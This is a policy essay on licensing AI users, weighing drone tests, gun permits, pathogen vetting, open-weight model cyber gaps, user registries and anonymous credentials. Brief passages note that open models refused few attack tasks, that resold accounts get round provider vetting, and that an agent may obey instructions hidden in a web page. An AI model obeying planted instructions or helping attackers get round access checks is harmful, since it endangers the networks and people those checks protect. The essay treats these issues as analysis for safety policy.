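The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST) may be the closest existing equivalent of a short compulsory AI course. American law requires everyone who flies a drone for fun under the usual recreational rules to pass it. According to Know Before You Fly's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)*, the test is free and online, and usually takes no more than 30 minutes. UAV Coach's *Take The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)* adds that candidates have unlimited attempts.

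Many flyers seem to have ignored the rule at first. The test launched in June 2021, and by March 2022 its administrators had issued 220,891 certificates, which DroneXL (2022) considered far too few given how many people had to take it. UAV Coach, one of several administrators, now says it has trained more than 300,000 flyers. The total has grown, but these counts don't show what share of flyers have passed.

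They don't show whether the drone test prevents accidents either. One administrator, Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, deletes candidates' personal information once they have their certificates, so its records can't be used to check whether those people later crashed less often. A drone will also take off whether or not its owner has a certificate, whereas an AI provider could refuse access to anyone without one.

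Commercial drone pilots face a harder test than recreational ones. *Section 5. UAS Pilot Testing, Certification and Responsibilities*, from the US aviation regulator (the FAA), requires them to qualify at an approved testing centre and keep their training current. An AI scheme could divide users in the same way, with a half-hour lesson for people who chat with a model and a practical exam for those who run agents on other people's systems.

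### Staged privileges for AI agents

On this evidence, supervised practice with gradually widening privileges is more likely to make users safer than a short course passed once, at least when they are using agents. The stages could be based on how much an agent does without asking, much like Toh and Jain's autonomy scale, but they would also depend on the user's record. Current access programmes don't move users up a tier for supervising an agent well.

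A new tester might begin with an agent that works only on a copy of the hospital's network and needs approval for every step. At the next stage, the agent could work on the real network, but only on listed machines, for a few hours at a time and with the tester present. It could make only changes that the tester can undo. After enough good work, the tester could let it run overnight or start further agents. Attacks on systems that keep patients alive might always need a second person's approval.

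Time served would be a poor test for promotion, because people can stop checking after a long run of good results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

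Practice would therefore have to include planted failures. The tester's agent might report a security hole that doesn't exist or ask to attack a machine that isn't on the agreed list, and the tester would have to notice. Users could also lose their privileges after a serious mistake. Britain already does this with new drivers, who lose their licence under a 1995 law if they collect six penalty points within two years of passing the test.

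Providers could enforce such limits more reliably than the police can enforce a ban on driving at night, because software can block unattended runs. Supervision would be harder to arrange. A large testing firm can pair a beginner with a senior colleague, but a freelancer has no colleagues to pair with. The provider could offer simulated tasks instead, although a simulation can't reproduce every oddity of a real hospital network.

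### How fast a syllabus would date

Ayre and colleagues based their lesson on what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024. By the time they published their results in November 2025, ChatGPT could draw on real sources, which removed some of the weaknesses the lesson was designed around. They expect that the skills people need will keep changing. A user who learned in 2024 to worry about missing sources would now need to learn that an answer can cite a convincing source and still be wrong.

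Advice to keep patient records out of unapproved services, give an agent no more access than it needs and check important claims independently should stay useful for a long time. Details about which tasks a model fails at, which settings restrict an agent and what the law says will change much sooner. For example, the EU's duty to train staff in AI literacy came up for amendment within a year of taking effect.

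A certificate could therefore require a practical exam on the lasting skills, then brief updates when something important changes, such as the release of agents that can work alone for much longer. Australia already updates its module periodically and asks agencies to consider annual refreshers. Under the AI driver's licence, by contrast, an international standards body would be responsible for updates. Such bodies often take years to agree on a standard, while OpenAI replaced its access tiers for security work after three months.

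## Would it keep out people who intend harm?

Certification would stop people who intend harm only if screeners could recognise them and those refused couldn't get similar help elsewhere. A provider could identify every extortionist who applied and still protect nobody if each of them then downloaded an equally good model.

### What screeners can check

Identity is the easiest thing to check, and the other checks depend on it. Checking it also deters people who won't give their real name.

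A criminal record lists past convictions, so checking it would miss first-time offenders and people the police never caught. This is a serious gap for computer crime because attackers often live in a different country from their victims. Many countries also don't share their records with foreign companies.

An employer can vouch for an applicant, but employers make mistakes. In 2024, American prosecutors charged several people with helping North Korean IT workers use real Americans' identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. An AI provider that relied on those companies' staff lists would have approved the impostors.

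Verifying an applicant's stated purpose is often the most informative check, because a third party can confirm it. A hospital's penetration tester can produce a signed agreement, and the provider can phone the hospital. But the agreement covers only the job the tester chose to mention, and the tester can later use the same access against another target.

No check reveals what a person will want next year. A tester who was honest when approved may later lose their job, fall into debt or give in to a threat. Screeners can repeat the checks and look for warning signs, but they are still using past behaviour to predict future behaviour.

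Prediction is especially hard when dangerous people are rare. Let $p$ be the share of applicants who intend harm, $s$ the share of those people whom the screening catches, and $f$ the share of honest applicants whom it wrongly refuses. The share of refusals that are correct is then

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a million people apply for a general licence and 100 of them intend harm. Suppose also that the screening catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly refuses only 1% of honest applicants, which is probably generous to the screening. It would let in ten dangerous people and turn away the other 90, along with about 10,000 honest applicants, so fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be correct.

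If one applicant in a hundred were dangerous, nearly half of the people refused by the same screening would be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they show why screening makes more sense for a small group seeking risky capabilities than for everyone who wants help writing a letter.

### The case for differential access

Supporters of "differential access" want people who defend computer systems to have better AI tools than attackers have, or at least to get the tools earlier. They don't expect to exclude every attacker. A developer would promote a low-risk model to everyone, manage access to a riskier one, and refuse access to the most dangerous models by default, with exceptions for a few defenders.

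The developer first rates the model's hacking skills on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest rating in any area, so a model that is a beginner at analysing malicious software but matches a state at breaking into networks is treated as dangerous.

Applicants are then judged on how securely they can use the model and how many other people depend on them. A company that makes an operating system would rank above a small clinic, because its fixes protect all of its customers and its account would be harder to steal.

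Applicants would first explain how they intend to use the model and, for higher levels of access, name the staff involved. The developer, or an outside body acting for it, would check the organisation's legal status and security practices and the backgrounds of particular employees. Approval could expire when the job is finished, for example once a team has found and fixed the flaws in one piece of software. Once approved, users would regularly have to prove their identity with a physical security key as well as a password. For the riskiest models, they might have to work at a secured terminal in a controlled building.

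In one version of this plan, which comes close to user certification, an independent body could accredit individuals as qualified security experts. This would help when the developer has a reason to refuse applicants because it competes with their employer.

Supporters concede that attackers may use open models just behind the frontier, steal a stronger model or build their own. They still favour some restrictions, but warn against an "offensive overhang", in which attackers have tools that most defenders can't get. A useful test for a certificate is therefore how much it delays attackers compared with defenders. If it delays a hundred attackers by a week and ten thousand hospital defenders by a month, it probably makes hospitals less safe.

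An attacker who can't pass the screening may instead try to break into an organisation that has, so the scheme depends on its members' security as well as their honesty.

### Permits to buy a handgun

Gun laws offer some of the best evidence on whether a barrier that some people get past can still reduce harm. Since 1995, Connecticut has required handgun buyers to get a permit, which involves a background check and a safety course of about eight hours. The rule resembles the AI driver's licence with screening added.

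*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of research methods, describes a study of Connecticut's permit law that used data from 1984 to 2005. The researchers built a "synthetic" Connecticut from a mix of states without such a law, weighted to resemble the real state before 1995. The permit law was associated with a 40% reduction in firearm homicides. A simpler comparison that didn't weight the states showed a smaller reduction.

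The 40% figure is open to dispute. The synthetic state was weighted heavily toward Rhode Island, so an unusual run of killings there could make Connecticut's law look more effective than it was. A later analysis that followed Connecticut until 2017 estimated a reduction of about 28%. The review also shows how unreliable single-state results can be. Laws that let police seize guns were associated with fewer firearm homicides in Connecticut but more in Indiana.

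Missouri provides the reverse test, because it abolished its permit law in 2007. The law had required buyers to get a permit from the local sheriff, who checked their background, but not to take a course. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University first estimated that the repeal raised the firearm homicide rate by about a quarter. A later estimate, covering more years, was 47%. Missouri also widened the right to use force in self-defence in 2007, and killings in St Louis rose sharply after 2014, so the repeal may not explain the whole increase.

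*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* compares changes within each of many states over time and finds that gun permit laws are associated with fewer firearm homicides. But states where homicides are already falling may be more likely to pass such laws, so the study can't show that the permits caused the difference.

Gun permits probably prevent some killings, though nobody knows how many. That is encouraging for AI certification, because it suggests that permits can stop some people even when there are plenty of illegal ways to get a gun, as there are in America. Missouri's experience also suggests that a background check can make a difference without a training course.

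The comparison with guns is weakest for planned crimes. Many shootings begin with a quarrel, and delaying access to a gun by a few days can prevent a shooting. Someone preparing to extort money from a hospital, however, has weeks to find another tool. A model is also easier to distribute than a gun, because one person can copy its files for thousands of others.

### Vetting people who handle dangerous pathogens

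The United States checks people who work with dangerous pathogens much more closely than it checks most gun buyers. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records before someone may handle a listed pathogen or toxin. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether the person is suitable and keep monitoring them for worrying behaviour.

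Congress introduced the individual checks after someone posted letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, so the case never went to trial. A scientific panel concluded in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from.

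If the FBI was right, the attacker was Ivins, an insider who would have passed almost any test of competence. He had a security clearance, a reputable employer, decades of experience and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. He also helped the FBI analyse the letters.

A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later found that Ivins' medical history should have ruled him out, had the army known about it. Deeper screening might have stopped him. But an AI provider could hardly demand psychiatric records from millions of users, and most people with such a history are not dangerous.

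The anthrax letters came before the FBI's current checks, so they aren't evidence that those checks fail. The United States hasn't had a comparable attack since, which is reassuring, but such attacks were extremely rare before the checks too.

Laboratory workers also have colleagues who may notice if someone starts working alone at night. An AI scheme would lack this safeguard, because a user of a frontier model can work from a bedroom, where the provider's monitoring software may be the only oversight.

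### How far behind the alternatives are

Someone refused by a provider can use an open-weight model instead, and how much capability they lose depends on how far those models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute measured this gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025.

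AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results are a better measure of the gap between models than of the danger to a real hospital.

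A model only a few months behind the frontier can still be much less capable if the frontier has just advanced sharply. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint British and American test of another Chinese model that July. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Anyone refused access to those American models that month would have lost a lot of cyberattack capability.

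That advantage didn't last long. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's successor matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The vetting therefore kept this level of hacking ability from the general public for about five months.

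Other measurements point to similar delays. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. For general AI ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on another general index.

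| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months behind Mythos 5 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | The best available at each time | 4 months |
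| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 months |

These figures start from the release of the closed models, but laboratories may have had equally strong private models earlier. They also don't show how far open-weight models trail in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

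The alternatives are close behind and often cheaper. At list prices in July, a long simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with either of two older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Safety training barely hindered the attacks. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but soon complied, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tests in December. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

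A government could also require companies that host the largest open-weight models to check users' certificates. These models are too big for an ordinary home computer, so most people pay a company to run them. The checks would stop some beginners, but a determined user could choose a host in another country or rent servers without telling the owner which model they were for.

### Attackers already use open models and resold accounts

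In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out much of a break-in. Most of this software was written for authorised testers like the hospital's. The agency said the attacks cost little because attackers combine the software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

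A user certificate would have no effect on the first of these unless hosting companies checked it too. The attackers also didn't need a frontier model's special abilities, because the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The software helped them by working faster and searching more thoroughly than a person, and it cost little to run on a large scale. Organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks with ordinary good security practice.

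Illegal resellers are a problem for any scheme that approves users, because they sell model access to people the provider has never checked. The accounts they use may be lent or sold by approved users, stolen, or opened by someone who deceived the screeners, and in each case the provider sees an approved customer.

Certification could even make the trade in accounts more profitable. If only certified users can use a powerful model, a certified account becomes worth more, and some holders will be tempted to rent theirs out. Physical security keys, which OpenAI already requires of individuals in its security programme, make accounts harder to steal but do less to stop owners from sharing them willingly.

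Gun permits give some reason to think certification could help. After Missouri repealed its permit requirement, the share of guns recovered by its police that came from in-state dealers rose from a little over half to about 70%. This suggests that the permit discouraged people from buying guns for criminals, perhaps because they had to go to the sheriff in person. A certificate in the holder's real name might similarly discourage people from lending their accounts, if they expected someone to notice.

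### What a leaky barrier can still do

A certificate could be useful without keeping everyone out, just as door locks are useful even though most can be picked. It could put off casual offenders, make misuse harder for others and give defenders time, even if it never stopped a state.

Certification seems most likely to deter casual offenders. Someone who is angry with a former employer may give up if access requires a passport and an afternoon of study. Identity verification probably accounts for most of this effect, because it makes offenders fear that the police could find them, while the course mainly adds a delay.

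The argument about costs is weaker for attacks that an open-weight model can carry out, because AISI's figures suggest that an attacker who is turned away may pay less for computing than one who is approved. The argument holds for work that only the newest closed models can do, because an attacker who is turned away has to wait, steal an account or pay a reseller.

Time may be the most valuable benefit. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare before the same abilities spread without safeguards. Five months is a lot of time for a software company that can send its customers a fix within a week, but much less useful to a hospital that may need years to replace an old scanner.

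Screening also takes some of this time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for authorised attack work within two weeks, which is almost a tenth of the five months between the release of Mythos 5 and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. A five-hour course would make little difference, but a two-month wait for an exam would take 40% of those five months. A certification scheme would therefore need to test defenders quickly, or let them qualify before a new model comes out.

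Defenders also have to use the lead well. The NCSC's David Chismon has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Many organisations would do best to spend the extra months on the ordinary security work that already prevents most attacks.

### Which offenders a certificate would affect

The table shows the predicted effects of a certificate that requires a short course, identity verification and a basic background check. These predictions are judgements, because nobody has tested such a scheme on AI users.

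| Offender | Skill and resources | Patience | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive beginner | Low | Low | Often gives up or uses a weaker model |
| Loner planning a serious attack | Low | High | Can pass the course; a background check helps only if there is something on record |
| Criminal seeking quick money | Moderate | Low | Uses an open-weight model or a resold account |
| Organised gang | High | High | Recruits a certified user or buys an account; some delay and expense |
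| Dishonest professional | High, with an employer's support | High | Passes every check |
| State intelligence service | Very high | High | Little or none |

The requirements are most likely to stop impulsive beginners, whom a frontier model could help a great deal. Beginners may depend on the model for every step of an attack that an expert could already write. Stopping them makes the requirements more useful than the number of people excluded would suggest. This benefit shrinks whenever an open-weight model becomes good enough to guide the same beginners.

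A patient person acting alone is more worrying, particularly in biology, where one success could kill many people. Such a person may have no criminal record and would be willing to spend twelve hours on a course. Asking for a specific project and a colleague who can confirm it, as Carter and Butchello propose for the riskiest biological tools, would be a much bigger obstacle than an exam.

Gangs and states can spread the effort and expense of getting past the checks over many attacks. A gang needs only one working account, and a state can set up a company with real offices and real employees. Even so, screening might force them to use fewer accounts, which would make unusual activity easier for a provider to spot.

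Dishonest professionals are the hardest to keep out because everything on their applications is true. Neither a harder exam nor a longer background check would help much. Requiring a colleague's approval for some actions might help, and so might a real chance of being identified afterwards.

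## How would a registry of certified users work?

A registry gives approved users a reason to behave because it links their accounts to people who can later be suspended or named. How much it intrudes on their privacy depends on who keeps it, what it records besides the certificates, and who is allowed to consult it.

### One user's path through the system

Suppose the hospital's penetration tester needs a certificate before running AI agents on a frontier model. The process below is hypothetical, but providers already have most of the technology for it.

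The tester first proves their identity to the issuer, the body that grants certificates. A selfie with an ID card may not be enough. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that AI tools can fake a realistic picture of anyone holding their supposed driving licence. The chip in a modern passport is harder to forge because the issuing state has signed the data cryptographically. The issuer also has to check that the tester doesn't already have a certificate, since otherwise anyone who lost one could get another.

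The applicant then takes the exam. The issuer must confirm that the person taking it is the passport holder, either by repeating the face check during an online exam or by using a test centre. If a separate organisation runs the exam, it only needs to tell the issuer that the applicant passed.

The issuer then puts a digital credential on the tester's phone or security key. The credential has a number and an expiry date, and it specifies what the holder may do, such as run agents on other people's networks. It carries the issuer's digital signature, which anyone can check but only the issuer can produce. When the tester signs in to a model, the provider can check the signature and make sure that nobody has suspended the credential without needing to see the tester's passport.

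From then on, the provider logs the tester's activity under the credential number. One night, the tester's agent attacks a server belonging to the hospital's payroll supplier. A filter flags the attack, a provider employee reviews it, and the provider suspends the account.

The registry decides separately whether to suspend the certificate as well. Suspension could put the tester out of work by cutting off access to every model, whereas losing one is only a nuisance. The registry should therefore require stronger evidence than a provider needs for its own service, and an automatic flag alone shouldn't be enough.

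The tester appeals and produces a contract in which the hospital listed the supplier's server by mistake. Someone other than the provider should hear the appeal. Aviation similarly has different organisations fly the planes, regulate the airlines and investigate accidents. The provider must also preserve the relevant logs as soon as it suspends someone, or it may delete the evidence before the hearing.

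Meanwhile, the supplier has gone to the police. The provider can give the investigator a credential number but not a name, so the investigator asks a court to order the issuer to identify the holder. A sensible law would limit the order to this incident and require the police to tell the tester about the order once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

### What providers already record

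*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people use a model after its release. It rates fifteen as deployable now, meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. That is a much lower standard than being reliable enough for a regulator. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

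The fifteen include most of what the tester's path requires. Providers can identify the account behind a request, trace the request, measure the account's usage, restrict access to particular customers and suspend them. Ansari bases this on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026.

At that time, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default, and Google kept its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. OpenAI also let approved customers keep the content of their requests out of the logs. For those customers, an investigator could use a registry to find the right account but still not learn what its owner had asked.

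Most of the audit tools that Ansari lists let customers' administrators see what their own staff have done. Regulators would need a separate way to get the records. Ansari suggests learning from banks, which have to report suspicious transactions. An AI provider could likewise report the attack on the payroll server without reporting the tester's other conversations.

But a conversation with a model often reveals more than a payment does. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unclear whether privacy law in Europe or the United States would permit enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

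### Three ways to keep the register

In the tester's case, the issuer knows the name and the provider knows what the tester did. Other designs divide this information differently.

A government could keep all the records in a central database. Providers would send it the user's certificate number at each sign-in, and it would reply whether the certificate was valid. A suspension would then apply at every provider, and the police would have one place to request records. But the government would also learn which models each person uses and when, unless providers downloaded a list of suspended numbers instead. A single agency could cut off anyone it disliked, and a technical failure could lock out every certified user in the country.

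Providers could instead keep separate lists, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their trusted-access programmes. No single organisation would then hold all the records, but a tester who uses three providers would have to hand over a passport three times, and a suspended user could try another company. A breach at Persona, which both Anthropic and OpenAI use to check identities, could still affect customers of both.

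With signed credentials, users hold their own proof of certification. The issuer publishes a revocation list, which identifies cancelled credentials by number and not by name, and providers check it at sign-in. The issuer doesn't need to know that a user has signed in anywhere. But a provider that updates its copy of the list once a day could admit someone whose credential the issuer cancelled that morning. And anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could produce convincing credentials for people who had never taken the exam.

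| | Central government database | Separate provider lists | Signed credentials and a revocation list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns what | The government knows names and certificates, and perhaps every sign-in | Each provider knows its own users' names and activity | The issuer knows names and certificates; providers know credential numbers and activity |
| Who can revoke | The government, for all providers | Each provider, for its own service | The issuer, for all providers; each provider, for its own service |
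| Moving to another provider | The new provider looks up the same entry | The user applies again | The user shows the same credential |
| What a breach exposes | Every certified user's identity, and perhaps their sign-in history | One provider's users, including their ID documents and possibly their conversations | At the issuer, names and certificates; at a provider, activity under numbers, plus any names in billing records |

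Signed credentials look like the best of the three for most users. They follow the tester from one provider to another, and a thief would have to break into two organisations to match names with conversations. But the tester shows the same number everywhere, so two providers that compared records could still work out that they had the same customer.

### Proving "certified" without giving a name

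Cryptography can remove even that number. Adler and colleagues describe "personhood credentials", which prove to a website that a user is a real person without revealing anything else about the user. These are a type of anonymous credential, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s and which can also prove other facts, such as the holder's age. The same method could prove that someone has passed an exam.

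The tester's phone would create two matching keys, one private and one public. The private key stays on the phone. Once the tester passes the exam, the issuer adds the public key to a list of certified users' keys. At sign-in, the phone proves to the provider that it holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The provider learns that the tester is certified but not which entry on the list is theirs.

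The provider still needs to recognise returning users, or the tester could open fifty accounts with one certificate. The phone therefore calculates a pseudonym:

$$n = F(k, s)$$

Here $k$ is the tester's private key, $s$ is the name of the service, and $F$ is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The same key and service always produce the same pseudonym $n$, so a provider can limit how many accounts each tester has or keep out someone it has banned. A different service gets a different pseudonym, and the two providers can't tell that both pseudonyms belong to the same tester.

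The issuer can record that someone has used a particular passport to get a credential without recording which key that person received. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can trace a user through the credential, even if the issuer and the providers pool their records.

This protection covers only the credential. The provider may still learn the tester's name from a payment card or from the hospital contract that the tester pastes into the chat. The list also has to be long, because proving that you are one of forty people certified to attack power grids reveals far more about your identity than proving that you are one of a million certified users.

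The design also makes the last step of the tester's path impossible, because the issuer has no record linking a pseudonym to a person and cannot name the person even if a court orders it to. Adler and colleagues intend this, since they argue that a fully private credential must keep its holder anonymous even when a government forces companies to hand over their records.

If lawmakers want to let courts identify users, they have to build that in from the start. One method is identity escrow, which cryptographers have studied since the 1990s. When the tester opens an account, the phone gives the provider an encrypted copy of the tester's name and proves that the copy is genuine. The provider can't decrypt it. A court, the issuer and a privacy regulator, for example, could each hold part of the key, so that they would have to act together to reveal the name. Such a credential would no longer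 meet Adler and colleagues' definition, because users would have to trust the keyholders not to conspire or lose their keys.

Lost phones cause a similar problem. If the issuer doesn't know which key belongs to the tester, it can't cancel that key when the tester reports a theft. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry periods as a partial answer. The exam result could last for years while the credential on the phone needed renewing every month, so a thief could use the credential for a few weeks at most.

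### Privacy makes accounts harder to link

An attacker can split a job among providers so that none of them sees anything alarming. For example, one provider's model looks for a flaw in a hospital's software, another writes the code to exploit it, and a third drafts the ransom note. Only someone who can link the three accounts would notice the pattern, but that ability would also let them compile a file on every honest user.

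The scheme's designers decide what $s$ stands for in the pseudonym formula, and that choice sets the balance between protecting privacy and enforcing bans. If $s$ is the name of a provider, the tester has a different pseudonym at each company, which keeps their accounts separate. But someone whom Anthropic has banned could then go to OpenAI without being recognized. If $s$ stands for all AI providers together, the tester has one pseudonym everywhere, so providers can enforce each other's bans without knowing anyone's name. But they could also link the tester's work at one company with their questions about a rash at another, and a single slip that revealed the tester's name would expose all of it.

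As a compromise, providers could use shared pseudonyms only for the riskiest tools. A tester who lost access to one provider's attack tools would lose access to every other provider's too, but their ordinary conversations with different providers would stay separate. The scheme would still need rules about who can add a pseudonym to the shared blacklist and a way for testers to appeal without giving up their anonymity.

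Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential, so that no single institution controls who gets online. However, having several issuers makes bans harder to enforce. With five issuers that don't share records, a banned tester could come back four times by going to a new issuer each time. The AI driver's licence has this weakness because its issuers compete.

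### When someone else gives the instructions

A credential identifies the person responsible for an account, who isn't always the person using it. Ten people at a hospital may share one connection to a model, or the hospital may build the model into software that hundreds of nurses use. The provider can then identify only the hospital. Requiring each nurse to sign in with a personal credential would be the clearest solution but also the most burdensome. Or the hospital could name a certified supervisor and keep its own record of who used the software. A court could order the hospital to produce that record, but a small clinic might keep a poor one.

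If a hospital buys access to a model through a cloud company, that company is better placed to check certificates than the model's developer. Ansari points out that cloud companies already identify their customers and can act on every request that passes through their platforms.

Account sharing is harder to prevent. Adler and colleagues expect that without limits on credentials, "authentication farms" will emerge, where people verify accounts and then hand them to bots. They recommend limiting the number of accounts per credential and regularly checking that the original holder still has it. A provider could also ask for the tester's security key again just before an agent launches an attack, but the tester could have lent the key to a colleague.

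AI agents add more steps between the certified person and the act. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who taps "Yes" when an AI app offers to speed up their internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one took the decisive step.

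Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for the task of connecting every AI action to a responsible human. They propose a new type of company that AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. The company's actions would have legal force only if they carried its digital certificate, and the agent in charge could pass limited permissions to others.

A user registry could adopt the permissions without creating a new type of company. The tester's credential would generate a temporary permit for the agent, such as one to scan twelve named machines until six o'clock. Any further agents would get narrower permits, all traceable to the tester. Adler and colleagues suggest a more private version, in which an agent proves that it acts for a real person without naming them. A website could then ban that person from using further agents, but they concede that a victim couldn't sue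 someone the credential doesn't identify.

Some of the technology for a registry exists. According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning to detect whether someone has altered them, and Google also signs the model's requests to use tools. These signatures show where the material came from but not who wanted the model to act.

Even a perfect chain of permits could identify the wrong person as the attacker, because an agent may follow instructions hidden in a web page. The log would then link the tester's permit to an attack that a stranger had planned. The tester might still be at fault for giving the agent too much freedom, but that is a different offence from ordering the attack.

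### South Korea's real-name rule

The main privacy objection to a registry is that someone will eventually steal it or use it for another purpose. The best-known example is South Korea's real-name rule for websites. From July 2007, sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day had to verify the identity of anyone who posted a message, normally by using their resident registration number, the national identity number. Lawmakers wanted to curb online abuse, which many people blamed for a series of celebrity suicides. In 2009, they lowered the threshold to 100,000 visitors.

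The identity verification rule still let users post under a nickname, much as a certified AI user might appear to a provider only as a number, but operators had to store users' real identities for investigators. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) says the authorities obtained this identity data for millions of web pages a year, without a warrant or notice to the writers. Open Net is a campaign group that grew out of the legal challenge to the rule, and the article's author testified as an expert in the case.

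The rule did little to reduce abuse. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, searched posts on two political forums for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions. The share of abusive posts fell on the forum that used nicknames but not on the one that had always shown real names, which suggests the rule had some effect. But the drop came from frequent posters, and occasional posters hardly changed.

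Other studies found an even smaller effect. Poynter (2012) cites research by the Korean communications regulator in which malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* describes a study in which two large portals deleted about 5% of posts both before and after the rule. It is also unclear whether the rule discouraged people from taking part. Cho and Kim found no such effect, but *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy* found that the number of comments fell on Daum, a large portal.

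These studies measured insults, so they are weak evidence about computer crime or biological weapons. The difference between frequent and occasional posters may still apply to AI users. A registry might make professional testers more careful, because they need their accounts every day, but it might have little effect on someone who opens an account for a single attack.

On 26 July 2011, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld. They stole data on about 35 million members, in a country of 49 million people. The data included names, phone numbers, email addresses, passwords and resident registration numbers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers Get Personal Information on 35 Million South Korean Users*. The company had reportedly encrypted some of the more sensitive items. The following month, Index on Censorship's *South Korea* (2011)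 reported that the government would go ahead with plans to scrap the rule.

South Korea's Constitutional Court acted first, when its eight judges unanimously struck down the real-name rule on 23 August 2012, as Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. According to CYRILLA's *Identity Verification System on Internet*, the court accepted that preventing illegal posts was a legitimate aim but held that there were less restrictive ways to achieve it, such as tracing users through their internet addresses.

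The judges also found that the rule didn't work well enough to justify its drawbacks. In Open Net's translation of the ruling, they observed that offenders could use another person's registration number and that ordinary users could move to foreign websites. Google had earlier switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube, and users got around this simply by changing their country setting. People without a registration number, including most foreigners, couldn't post. The judges objected that long-term storage exposed everyone's data to theft or misuse and treated "all people as potential criminals".

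The rule was only partly to blame for the 2011 theft. It didn't cause the weakness in SK Communications' security, and the company would have had its members' email addresses and passwords without it. The company may well have had their registration numbers too, since most large Korean websites verified identities at sign-up before the rule took effect, according to Cho and Kim.

The rule turned a common business practice into a legal duty, so a cautious company couldn't stop collecting the data. Inside Privacy's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users* argues that this made the breach worse. That is plausible, but the published accounts don't show how many of the stolen numbers the company held only because of the rule.

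The court's argument about free speech only partly applies to AI, since the rule covered public posts and most people use a model in private. The risk of a breach is at least as relevant and could be greater, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a tester's conversations may describe flaws that the hospital hasn't fixed yet. A stolen list of certified testers would also show criminals whose accounts were worth stealing.

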